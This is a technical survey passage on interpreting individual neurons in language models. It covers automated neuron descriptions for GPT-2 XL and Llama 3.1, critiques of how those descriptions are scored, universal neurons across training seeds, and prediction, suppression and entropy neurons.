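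Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's vector space, where the four collections occupy separate regions. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore come from a different neighbourhood in each collection, and each group looks coherent because neighbouring sentences resemble each other. Some trends along a neuron's axis were real, though. Within a single collection, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily as the neuron's value increased in 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. Only 7.4% of pairs showed such a trend in both the novels and the question-answering passages.

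These "neurons" are coordinates of the final residual-stream vector at a special token that opens the text, not MLP neurons, so there was little reason to expect them to be more readable than random directions. The study therefore doesn't show whether MLP neurons are more readable than random directions. Its warning about reading only the examples that activate a neuron most strongly does apply to MLP neurons, as Gurnee's "prime factors" neuron showed.

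### OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2 XL

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), they ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2 XL's training data through the model and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. GPT-4 then wrote a short description of each neuron from the five excerpts with the highest activations, shown as lists of tokens with activations scaled from 0 to 10.

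GPT-4 then had to work backwards. Given only the description and some text, it predicted a number from 0 to 10 for each token. To get a finer prediction, the team averaged the eleven possible numbers, weighting each by the probability that GPT-4 gave it. If $s_t$ is the simulated activation on token $t$, $a_t$ the real one, and $\bar s$ and $\bar a$ are their averages, the description's score is the correlation

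$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)(a_t - \bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2 \,\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}}.$$

A score of 1 means that the simulation matches the neuron exactly up to a change of scale, and 0 means that the two have no linear relation. The team computed each score on ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random.

Most descriptions scored poorly. The average was 0.151, and a correlation of that size accounts for only about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activations. In most layers the most common score was close to zero, and scores fell with depth. According to OpenAI's announcement, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, more than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but most of these neurons were "not very interesting". People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, but theirs also scored low. Scores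 rose when the team used a more capable model to write the descriptions, or asked GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its descriptions.

The often-quoted figure of 1.7% appears to be the share of neurons that score above 0.7, the point at which a description accounts for roughly half of the variation. It is easily confused with the roughly 1,700 neurons that score 0.8 or above, which are 0.6% of the total. Since 1.7% would be about 5,200 neurons, that figure must refer to a cut-off lower than 0.8. Neither number is the share of neurons that GPT-4 "understood", because both depend on a cut-off and on the ten excerpts.

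### Strong activations and all activations

OpenAI's score mainly tests whether a description predicts a neuron's strong activations. A description can do this and still fail to predict the neuron's activations on ordinary text or its effect on the model's output. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested for both failures in the descriptions that received the highest confidence from GPT-4's own scoring.

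They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with a score of at least 0.8. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron is active on every string that fits the description and on no others. To look for false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each in a sentence. To look for false negatives, they searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fitted. They checked the resulting sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid and dropped the rest.

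On average, neurons were inactive on 36% of the strings that fitted their descriptions (a precision of 0.64), and half of the strings on which they were active did not fit the descriptions (a recall of 0.50). The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, was active on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class but not on "Thursday" in one about grocery shopping. It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence that named no day.

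Among the 300 neurons, those with higher scores from OpenAI's method did not have higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1), but all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow can hide a relation. Huang's test is also strict because it counts any activation above zero as active. Some of the false negatives may be weak activations that GPT-4's descriptions were not meant to cover.

Descriptions can have both high scores and high error rates because of how OpenAI chose the excerpts. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". The mistake can lower the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If it occurs in one excerpt in a thousand, the chance of that is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5%, so the wrong description nearly always gets a perfect score.

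The score can also be high when a description misses many of a neuron's activations. Suppose a neuron has activation 10 on dates, which make up one token in a thousand, and activation 2 on a scattered 5% of other tokens. A simulation from the description "dates" predicts 10 on dates and 0 elsewhere. In ten excerpts of 64 tokens, five with one date each and five with none, the correlation between predicted and actual activations is about 0.89. Over ordinary text it is about 0.58. The weak activations missing from the description also add ten times as much in total to the residual stream as the activations on dates, since they average $0.05 \times 2 = 0.1$ per token, compared with $0.001 \times 10 = 0.01$ for dates.

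Later work on evaluation also attributes the problem to sampling. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) ran sanity checks on 18 ways of scoring descriptions in vision and language models, and only five passed, including correlation and F1. Sampling top-activating and random inputs failed, as did testing only inputs that strongly activate a neuron. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), most evaluations still test only strongly activating inputs, so they miss a neuron's weaker activations and the inputs that fit the description but don't activate the neuron.

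Vague wording adds to the errors. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". The description "mentions of pizza and related food items" might or might not cover pasta, and "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" doesn't specify whether a question mark should activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might work better than English. A program would give definite predictions, but it is hard to see how it would express a topic such as reinforcement learning.

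### What a described neuron does to the output

OpenAI's announcement gives an example of what its descriptions omit. A neuron that is active on full stops might help the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences, but its description would be "full stops" in either case.

Huang and colleagues tested neurons' effects by swapping their activations between two prompts. Given "The year after 2023 is", GPT-2 XL continues with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, giving it its activation from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The team built such tasks for four concepts that cover about 27% of the descriptions: numbers, verbs, locations and expressions of time. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, choosing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. They measured how often the output changed to the answer the other prompt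 called for.

They found no task in which swapping one neuron changed the model's answer in the expected way. This is only weak evidence against the descriptions, because a neuron may contribute to an answer without being able to change it alone. Comparing ways of choosing many neurons is more informative. Neurons whose descriptions matched the concept, taken in order of score, had about as much effect as the same number of random neurons, though descriptions of numbers did somewhat better than chance. In every task, the team got much larger effects by ignoring the descriptions and choosing neurons whose activations tracked the relevant tokens. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the tokens accounted for 80% of the layer's effect.

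Some neurons did carry these concepts, but the descriptions did not identify them. Using the descriptions to choose which neurons to edit would have worked about as well as choosing at random. The result is limited to GPT-2 XL and a few concepts, and neurons that only detect a number may differ from those that use it in a calculation.

### Transluce's descriptions of Llama 3.1

OpenAI's scores were low partly because its procedure was crude. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, a non-commercial research lab, described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter chat model.

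Llama's gated neurons can have negative activations, so the team described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. One neuron activated most positively on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern Sierra" and most negatively on text about the Pacific Northwest. The texts came from a million chat conversations and ten billion tokens of web pages, which partly addresses the warning from the BERT research.

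GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote many candidate descriptions for a neuron, each from a different selection of 10 to 20 strong excerpts. The excerpts marked the activating tokens, which gave better descriptions than listing a number beside every token. A simulator then scored the candidates, and the team kept the best. For one neuron, five candidates scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The low-scoring ones referred to technical terms or to stability. The highest-scoring one listed word fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB".

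Choi and colleagues generated 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the best ones. For the full database, they sampled 25 candidates from the fine-tuned model for each sign of each neuron's activation and again kept the best. Their simulator was a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model that they had trained to predict activations from a description, because prompting a large model for every candidate would have been too slow. The database cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

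The reported average scores, 0.61 for these descriptions and 0.55 for human ones, come from 100 random neurons rather than the full database. The human descriptions came from one of the researchers, chosen from four because that person's descriptions scored highest. The table gives the averages on new text under two simulators.

| Simulator | Automatic descriptions | Human descriptions | Neurons on which the automatic description won |
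|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Prompted Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The machine's advantage over the human is real but small, and the conditions favoured the machine. It had 25 attempts per neuron, while the human wrote three descriptions on average, and the team's experiments show that the best score rises quickly with the first few extra attempts. The simulator had also been fine-tuned on descriptions like the ones it was scoring, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it may have learned links between wording and activations that mean nothing to a human reader. Some later comparisons of neurons with SAE features have also used human ratings.

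OpenAI's score of 0.15 and Transluce's 0.61 are not directly comparable, because the model, the texts and the simulator all differ. Transluce also scored each description on 20 top excerpts and only five random ones, while OpenAI used five of each. With a prompted simulator, which follows OpenAI's method more closely, Transluce's score is 0.38, which still suggests real progress in predicting strong activations. Transluce's scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again, whereas OpenAI's fell steadily with depth.

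The new descriptions do little to predict the rest of a neuron's activity. Choi and colleagues point out that when a neuron matters for a behaviour they want to explain, its activation is sometimes well below the range they described. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. Their interface lets users find neurons by description and change the activations of whole groups. After early trials, they concluded that steering a model needs more precise descriptions and a score that rewards precision. The descriptions still cover only when a neuron is active and leave out how it affects later layers.

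### Several descriptions for one neuron

A single description works poorly for a polysemantic neuron, because it either covers only one of several meanings or is too vague to predict the neuron's activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) replaces the single description with a weighted sum of concepts, such as one weight for "dog" and another for "pet". This sum can also represent weaker activations. In *NeuronScope* (2026), Liu, Miao and colleagues write a separate description for each meaning.

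Like the earlier methods, NeuronScope starts with the texts that activate a neuron most strongly. GPT-4o writes broad descriptions of these texts, then splits the descriptions into single conditions, such as "this neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". A second model turns the conditions into vectors, and a clustering algorithm groups nearby vectors. The condition nearest the centre of each group becomes a draft description. GPT-4o revises each draft up to five times, with eight candidates per round, and keeps the candidate whose simulated activations correlate best with the real ones.

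Liu and colleagues applied this to four layers in each of three models. In each layer they took the 200 neurons that were active most often. The table shows the range of results across layers.

| Model | Descriptions per neuron | Score before revision | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

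Revision raised the score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. Since each round keeps the highest-scoring candidate, some rise was almost certain. The larger claim, that several descriptions predict a neuron better than one, has weaker support. Liu and colleagues scored NeuronScope with and without revision, but both versions have the same number of descriptions. They compare it with Transluce's method only through side-by-side examples, without scores. The most frequently active neurons may also be unusually polysemantic, so the counts are weak evidence about a typical neuron.

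The counts also depend on GPT-4o's phrasing and on how finely the algorithm divides the phrases. Transluce's method described one Llama neuron as responding to certain American cities, including Corvallis, Pullman, Stillwater and Rolla. NeuronScope gave it three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions, and the name of any town in the world. Each description includes the one before it, so they look more like three guesses at how general one meaning is than three separate meanings.

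Another neuron, in layer 5, received six descriptions, all about computer code and three of them about comments or the symbol "#". GPT-4o's first description of that neuron had been about words such as "calculate" and "compute", but none of the final six mentions calculation. The method can therefore describe one meaning several times and omit another. How many neurons really have several meanings was still disputed in 2026, when other researchers re-audited the neurons of GPT-2 XL.

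## Universal neurons in GPT-2 models trained from different seeds (from 2024)

Researchers can gather evidence about a neuron without interpreting it by training the same model again from different random seeds, the numbers that fix its starting weights, and checking whether the same neuron comes back. By contrast, written descriptions of neurons depend on the texts someone chose to read, and probes depend on the labels someone chose to test.

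Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, does not change the model's behaviour. Neuron 5 in one model therefore need not resemble neuron 5 in another, and finding its counterpart requires a search. If neurons were an arbitrary way to divide up a layer's computation, as coordinates are for the residual stream, the second model's neurons would match no better than random directions. A neuron that appears in every training run probably results from the data and architecture rather than chance.

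A neuron that recurs across models trained from different seeds is not necessarily a natural unit. It may recur for a trivial reason, such as responding to the token that marks the start of every text. A neuron can also have one clear meaning in a single model and no counterpart in the others.

### Matching neurons by correlation

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), led by the same researcher as the sparse-probing study, tested whether the same neurons appear in models trained from different seeds. The team used five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium that others had trained, and repeated the experiment on a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. They deliberately kept the architecture and training data the same. Changing the seed is about the smallest change possible, so the share of neurons that recur across seeds should be a rough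 upper limit on the share that would recur after larger changes.

The researchers ran 100 million tokens of varied text through the models and computed the correlation between every neuron in model a and every neuron in models b, c, d and e. OpenAI had used the same correlation coefficient to score neuron descriptions, but here it compared two neurons' activations on the same tokens. GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons, which gives nearly 39 billion pairs. Storing one model's activations would take about 39 terabytes at four bytes each, so the team kept running totals and calculated the correlations from them at the end.

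The highest of 98,304 correlations will be well above zero even if the two models have nothing particular in common. To allow for this, the team multiplied each layer's activations in the other model by a random matrix, which roughly rotates them, and searched among the resulting mixtures of neurons as well. A neuron's excess correlation is

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m \in \{b,c,d,e\}} \Big(\max_j \rho^{m}_{ij} - \max_j \bar\rho^{m}_{ij}\Big),$$

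where $\rho^{m}_{ij}$ is the correlation of neuron $i$ with neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar\rho^{m}_{ij}$ is its correlation with mixture $j$. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, and noted that no principle picks out that number.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a neuron in model a has activations of 0, 4, 0, 0, 2 and 0 on six tokens, and a neuron in model b has activations of 0, 3, 0, 0, 3 and 0. Both average 1. The products of the deviations from the average add up to 12, and the squared deviations to 14 and 12, so the correlation is $12/\sqrt{14 \times 12}$, or 0.93. If this is the best match in model b, and the best matches in the other three models have correlations of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.80, the average is 0.87. If the best random mixtures of neurons in the four models have correlations of 0.30, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.30, the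 baseline is 0.30 and the excess correlation is 0.57, so the neuron counts as universal. A neuron with an average best match of 0.75 and a baseline of 0.40 would not, because random mixtures also correlate fairly well with it, leaving an excess of only 0.35.

The baseline is fairly easy to beat. Beating it shows that neurons in one model match those in another better than random directions do, but not that they match better than every other set of directions, such as SAE latents. The comparison with random directions is the relevant one for a privileged basis.

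### The share that recurs

| Model | Neurons | Share with excess correlation above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 4.16% |
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1.23% |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 36,864 | 1.26% |

The claim that 1–5% of neurons are universal comes from these figures. For GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues also give a count of 1,253 neurons, or 1.27%. They suggest that the share may fall as models grow, since GPT-2 small has the highest share. Size alone is an unlikely explanation, because in their table the Pythia model has as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 small but less than a third of its share. The two models differ in training data, in how they encode position, and in dropout, which only the GPT-2 models used.

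A neuron that recurs in one other model tends to recur in all of them. For neurons above the threshold, the best match in the most similar model scored only 0.105 higher on average than the best match in the least similar one. A neuron's closest match is usually at a similar depth in the other model, even though the search covered every layer. Training from a new seed therefore seems to reproduce roughly the same division of labour between layers, even where it does not reproduce the individual neurons.

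### What universal neurons look like

Universal neurons differ from others in the same layer in ways that one can measure without knowing what they respond to. They have large weights, which suggests that they are useful, because training penalised large weights. Their input bias is strongly negative, so they are seldom active. For most neurons, the input to the nonlinearity, $x \cdot k_i + b_i$, follows a bell curve over the 100 million tokens. For universal neurons it is usually negative and occasionally very large, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to one specific thing.

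Part of this contrast may come from the measure, because a few large activations can dominate a correlation. Suppose two neurons both have activation 10 on the same 1% of tokens, and on all other tokens their activations vary independently around zero with a variance of 0.1. Their correlation is about 0.91, even though their activations are unrelated on 99% of tokens. A neuron with one strong meaning and many weak ones could therefore pass the test on the strong meaning alone.

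To find out what the universal neurons respond to, the team read the texts for many of them and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token yes or no, for instance by whether it contains a digit. The score is the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that the label accounts for:

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2_{\text{no}} + \beta\,\sigma^2_{\text{yes}}}{\sigma^2},$$

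where $\beta$ is the share of tokens labelled yes, $\sigma^2$ is the variance over all tokens, and the other two are the variances within each group. Take an invented neuron that averages 5 on the 1% of tokens with the label and 0 on the rest, with variances of 1 and 0.05 inside the groups. The total variance is about 0.307, the variance left inside the groups is about 0.06, and the score is 0.81.

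| Family | What the activation depends on | Example | Where these neurons are common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | The current word or piece of a word | A neuron for "an" | First two layers |
| Alphabet | A single letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it | Neurons for 18 of the 26 letters | A subclass of the single-token neurons |
| Previous token | The token before the current one | A neuron active after a token with a comma | Layers 4 to 6, counting from 0 |
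| Position | How far into the text the token is | A neuron whose activation follows the token count, whatever the words | First three layers |
| Syntax | A grammatical property | Neurons for negation, plurals and verb forms | No particular depth |
| Context | The topic or kind of text | Neurons for places in Canada, in Japan and in Latin America, and one for medical text | Not tied to a depth |

Some of these neurons are surprising because they seem redundant. The model already has a learned vector for each token, but some single-token neurons add distinctions that this vector does not contain. They respond differently to "an" as a whole word, at the start of "anagram" and in the middle of "gigantism". Gurnee and colleagues describe such neurons as an extension of the table of token vectors. Position neurons are just as puzzling, since GPT-2 also learns a vector for every position. Previous-token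 neurons duplicate what attention can do, and the team warn that having so many ways to compute the same thing makes ablation results hard to interpret.

Universal neurons also often have near-duplicates within the same model. For example, 105 of them respond to the marker at the start of a text. "Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" considers whether the duplicates could be left over from earlier in training, or whether the penalty on large weights favours spreading a job over several neurons. But few turned out to be exact copies when their weights were compared, which better fits two other explanations: the neurons share a common feature but have different rarer ones, or they make separate noisy estimates that the model averages.

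The automatic tests work best for properties that are easy to label, such as spelling. For topics, the team relied on data source names and a rough topic model, and they expect to have missed many readable neurons. They also sorted some neurons by output weights and found ones that favour or suppress groups of words, set the model's confidence or switch off attention heads.

### Two ways to read 1–5%

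Gurnee and colleagues took the low figure as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for most of what a network does. The models shared an architecture and training data, which should have made matches as likely as possible, yet at least 95% of neurons had no close match across the models. An explanation of a typical neuron in GPT-2 medium will therefore probably not apply to any neuron in a copy trained from a different seed.

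The search used no labels, descriptions or assumptions about what a neuron should mean, yet the team could usually interpret the few neurons that recurred across models. A neuron for Canadian places is very unlikely to appear in five separate models by chance. Recurrence is therefore a good way to find neurons worth studying, whatever it implies about the others.

The evidence that universal neurons are interpretable is weaker than the evidence that they recur across seeds. The team inspected the neurons knowing that they were universal, did not report what share of them passed one of the automatic tests, and did not inspect ordinary neurons in the same way. A comparison with ordinary neurons would have mattered because Bolukbasi's annotators had found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons.

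The figure of 1–5% also depends heavily on the threshold. In a later study of GPT-2 small, described below, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 doubled the share of universal neurons to about 11%, and raising it to 0.6 reduced the share to 2.4%. A neuron can also be interpretable without recurring across seeds. In a model with more features than neurons, only some rare features can have a neuron of their own, and which ones do could differ between seeds. Those neurons would be easy to interpret in both models but would not match.

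### What matching single neurons misses

A second model may also contain the same features as the first but spread them differently over its neurons. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, worked out how much this lowers the scores. If a neuron in one model carries a single feature, and its best counterpart in the other model sums $n$ independent features in equal measure, the correlation between them is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.71 for two features, 0.58 for three and 0.5 for four. With a baseline of 0.30, as in the invented example above, even a mixture of two features gives an excess of only 0.41, so the neuron fails the test.

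Correlations are even lower if both models mix features. For example, one model's neurons might combine features (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and so on, while the other's combine (2, 3), (4, 5), (6, 7) and so on. Each neuron then shares one of its two features with its best match, so the correlations are 0.5, and no neuron would count as universal even though the models represent the same features.

The same loss of correlation appears without superposition when one model splits a feature across more neurons than another does. If a neuron in one model is active on all capitalised words, and two neurons in another are each active on half of them, the first neuron's correlation with either of the two is again about 0.71. Rotation has a similar effect. If two neurons in one model carry one feature each, and two neurons in another carry the sum and the difference of those features, a linear map recovers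 either pair from the other, but no neuron in one pair correlates above 0.71 with a neuron in the other.

Longon and colleagues checked that training produces such arrangements. They trained pairs of small networks from different seeds to store 64 features, each present 10% of the time, in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. They then compared how the two networks distributed the features that both had stored. Almost every neuron's best match scored below 0.5. When they trained an SAE on each network and matched latents instead of neurons, the scores rose sharply for networks with 16 and 32 neurons but fell for those with 8, possibly because networks that small had stored few features in common.

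The team also trained pairs of image classifiers from different seeds. In a late layer, SAE latents matched across seeds better than the original units did in both architectures. In a middle layer, the latents matched better in one architecture and worse in the other.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to GPT-2, because Longon and colleagues did not test language models, and in their vision transformer they compared coordinates of an MLP layer's output, not its neurons. Nobody knows the true features of an image classifier, and the researchers concede that an SAE might itself create some of the similarity. Their calculation does show that two models can learn the same features and still have few matching neurons, so the 1–5% of neurons that matched in GPT-2 does not measure how similar the models are.

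### When universal neurons appear in training

The copies of GPT-2 small that Gurnee and colleagues compared come with checkpoints saved during training, so it is possible to see when neurons become universal. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared all five copies a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training, at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps. It used the same excess correlation, but on 5 million tokens instead of 100 million, and compared each neuron in model a with one other model at a time. The table gives the average share of universal neurons at three thresholds.

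| Training steps | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

At every threshold, the share of universal neurons rises quickly and then levels off. Nandan and colleagues conclude that universal neurons emerge early, but at a threshold of 0.5 the first checkpoint already has 83% of the share found at the last. Most universal neurons had therefore formed by the first checkpoint, and it is unclear whether they took 1,000 steps or 90,000 to form. The 5.71% is higher than the 4.16% in the earlier study, perhaps because a neuron now had to match in only one other model, rather than match well on average across four.

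The team also measured persistence, the probability that a neuron which is universal at one checkpoint is still universal at a later one. It was above 80% overall, well above the roughly 5% expected if a neuron's status at each checkpoint were random. Persistence was lowest from about the third to the sixth of the 12 layers and exceeded 90% in the last two. It measures only whether a neuron remains universal, so a neuron could persist even if its best match, or what it responds to, changed.

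To test whether the model relies on these neurons, Nandan and colleagues set all the universal neurons to zero. This substantially changed the model's next-token probabilities and raised its loss, while zeroing non-universal neurons had little effect. The pattern held at all three checkpoints and with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6. It also held when they zeroed neurons one layer at a time, with by far the largest effect in the first layer. That is one of the layers where single-token neurons are common, and every later layer depends on its output.

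The control group makes this result hard to interpret. In describing the main experiment, the team say the control ablated all non-universal neurons. That would be about 94% of the model's neurons, and GPT-2 could hardly lose so many with minimal change. The control was more likely a smaller sample, but they do not give its size or explain how they chose it. A good control would also match the universal neurons in weight size. Universal neurons have unusually large weights, and removing neurons with large weights should do more damage whether or not they recur across seeds. So the experiment makes it plausible that the model uses its universal neurons, but it does not show that they matter because they are universal.

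### Beyond GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues did not test larger models because few research groups can afford to train several from different seeds, and they did not compare families of models because each family splits text into tokens differently. In June 2026, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues addressed both problems in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They compared neurons in existing models from four families, Pythia, GPT-2, Meta's OPT and Qwen2.5, with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. To line up the tokens, they cut the text wherever both models had a token boundary and averaged each neuron's activations within each piece.

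The matching rule is also different. A pair counts if each neuron is the other's best match in the opposite model, with no minimum correlation. The counts therefore cannot be compared with the 1–5%. The neurons also have to match across models that differ in training data and architecture as well as starting weights. The rule produces few matches by chance. Untrained networks gave very few, and only 20 to 100 pairs remained when the team scrambled the order of one model's activations.

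The number of matched neurons grew roughly as $N^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of neurons per model and $\alpha$ was between 0.5 and 0.7 depending on the model families. At an exponent of 0.6, the largest models (about 2 million neurons) would have roughly ten times as many matches as the smallest (about 40,000), but the share of neurons that match would be only about a fifth as large. The fits look excellent, but each curve rests on only three to six pairs of models. The direction is still clear, and it supports the suspicion that the share of universal neurons shrinks in larger models. None of these studies tested this directly by comparing larger models trained from different seeds.

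Dravid and colleagues explain the exponent with a model of how a network divides limited capacity among features. They rank the features by importance, and the importance of the feature at rank $r$ is proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ above 1. Let $s_r$ measure how cleanly the network isolates a feature: in the neuron most devoted to it, the variance due to that feature divided by the variance due to everything else. The network maximises

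$$\sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N,$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up an already clean feature brings little. The best allocation is

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \ \text{ for } r < r_0, \qquad s_r = 0 \ \text{ otherwise},$$

and the budget makes the cut-off $r_0$ grow as $N^{1/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 2, a network with four times as many neurons isolates features only twice as far down the list. When two models isolate a feature equally well, their neurons for it correlate at $s_r/(1+s_r)$, which is 0.8 for $s_r = 4$ and 0.5 for $s_r = 1$. Only well-isolated features therefore yield matches, and their number also grows as $N^{1/\beta}$.

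The exponent itself is weak support for this account, because $\beta$ is a free parameter that can be chosen to fit any growth slower than $N$. The model also assumes that features always outnumber neurons. Its prediction that matched neurons become cleaner as language models grow, while the rest stay mixed, is more testable.

The results are consistent with that prediction, as far as the measures go. In larger Pythia models, code and mathematics are increasingly overrepresented among the texts that most strongly activate matched neurons. Randomly chosen unmatched neurons show no such shift, and all Pythia models had the same training text. The team also found a large difference between one matched and one unmatched neuron, though this is only a single pair. Both were in the same layer of the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, and both were chosen because their top texts looked like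 JavaScript. The matched neuron picked out JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages with an F1 of 0.98, while the unmatched neuron reached 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 of a random selection.

Matched neurons were distributed across layers less regularly than in GPT-2. They were spread over many layers and sometimes concentrated in the early ones, and no pattern held across all model sizes.

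Dravid and colleagues compared whole populations of neurons by their output weights, measuring whether each neuron strongly affects the scores of a few words or slightly affects those of many. In Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, matched neurons concentrated their effects on fewer words as models grew, while the average for the other neurons stayed near the value expected of a neuron with no preference. As the team point out, this measure is a proxy for having one meaning. A neuron could raise the scores of a few related words and still respond to several unrelated kinds of text.

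## Neurons that set confidence and favour or suppress tokens (from 2023)

Probes and written descriptions start from the texts that activate a neuron. Researchers can also start from the neuron's output weights and work out how it changes the model's prediction whenever it is active.

### Reading a role from output weights

Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the model's unembedding matrix gives one number per token. Each number is how much one unit of the neuron's activation raises or lowers that token's logit, the score that softmax converts into a probability.

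Geva's annotators had read the top 30 words of such lists. Gurnee and colleagues, who studied GPT-2 models trained from different seeds, measured the shape of the whole list. Skew measures whether the extreme values are mostly high or mostly low. Kurtosis measures how much of the spread comes from a few extreme values, and is 3 for a bell curve. The table applies these measures to invented neurons in a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens and pairs each with a real neuron from GPT-2 medium.

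| Role | Invented effect on the logits | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis | Real example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +1 for 10 tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.01 | 9.8 | 98 | Raises whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years |
| Suppression | −1 for 10 tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.01 | −9.8 | 98 | Lowers tokens that contain an opening bracket |
| Partition | +1 for 500 tokens, −1 for the rest | 1 | 0 | 1 | Raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers the others |

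In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle layer onwards. At the very end of the network, suppression neurons abruptly became more common than prediction neurons. Almost all the late-layer neurons that recurred across seeds had one of the roles in the table.

A suppression neuron for years lowers their probability, yet it is active far more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons are active when a year is plausible but not certain, and that many prediction and suppression neurons for the same tokens combine into a better-calibrated estimate. They offer this explanation as an intuition, but the pattern contradicts the view that MLP layers build predictions only by promoting words.

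Reading a neuron's role this way assumes that its output reaches the unembedding unchanged. This is a fair approximation in the last few layers, but a vector written in layer 2 passes through many other layers first. Even the last layer's output is normalised before the unembedding, and some neurons have almost all of their effect through this normalisation.

### Entropy neurons

Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons with large weights, which are probably useful to the model. One such neuron, in the last layer of GPT-2 medium, had less effect on the logits than any other neuron, judging by the variance of its effects across tokens. A last-layer neuron can affect only the logits, so this neuron's large weights seemed to serve no purpose.

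The explanation lies in layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. If $x$ is the final residual stream and $e_w$ is the unembedding vector of token $w$, then, leaving out some learned constants, the token's logit is

$$z_w = e_w \cdot \frac{x - \text{mean}(x)}{\text{sd}(x)}.$$

A neuron that adds a long vector to $x$ raises the standard deviation. If the unembedding maps that vector to nearly zero, the numerator hardly changes for any token, so all the logits shrink by the same factor. Suppose the part of $x$ that affects the logits has length 3 and the neuron adds a vector of length 5.2 at right angles to it. The total length rises from 3 to $\sqrt{9 + 27} = 6$, so every logit halves.

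If the logits of three tokens are 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Halving the logits to 2, 1 and 0 changes the probabilities to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The ranking stays the same, but the model is less confident. Entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, rises from 0.44 to 0.83. Gurnee and colleagues therefore called neurons with this effect entropy neurons. They also found a neuron that lowers entropy, and its output weights point in almost the opposite direction.

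Their evidence came from fixing the activations at values that may not occur in ordinary text. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied the neurons at their normal activations and tested each step of the mechanism.

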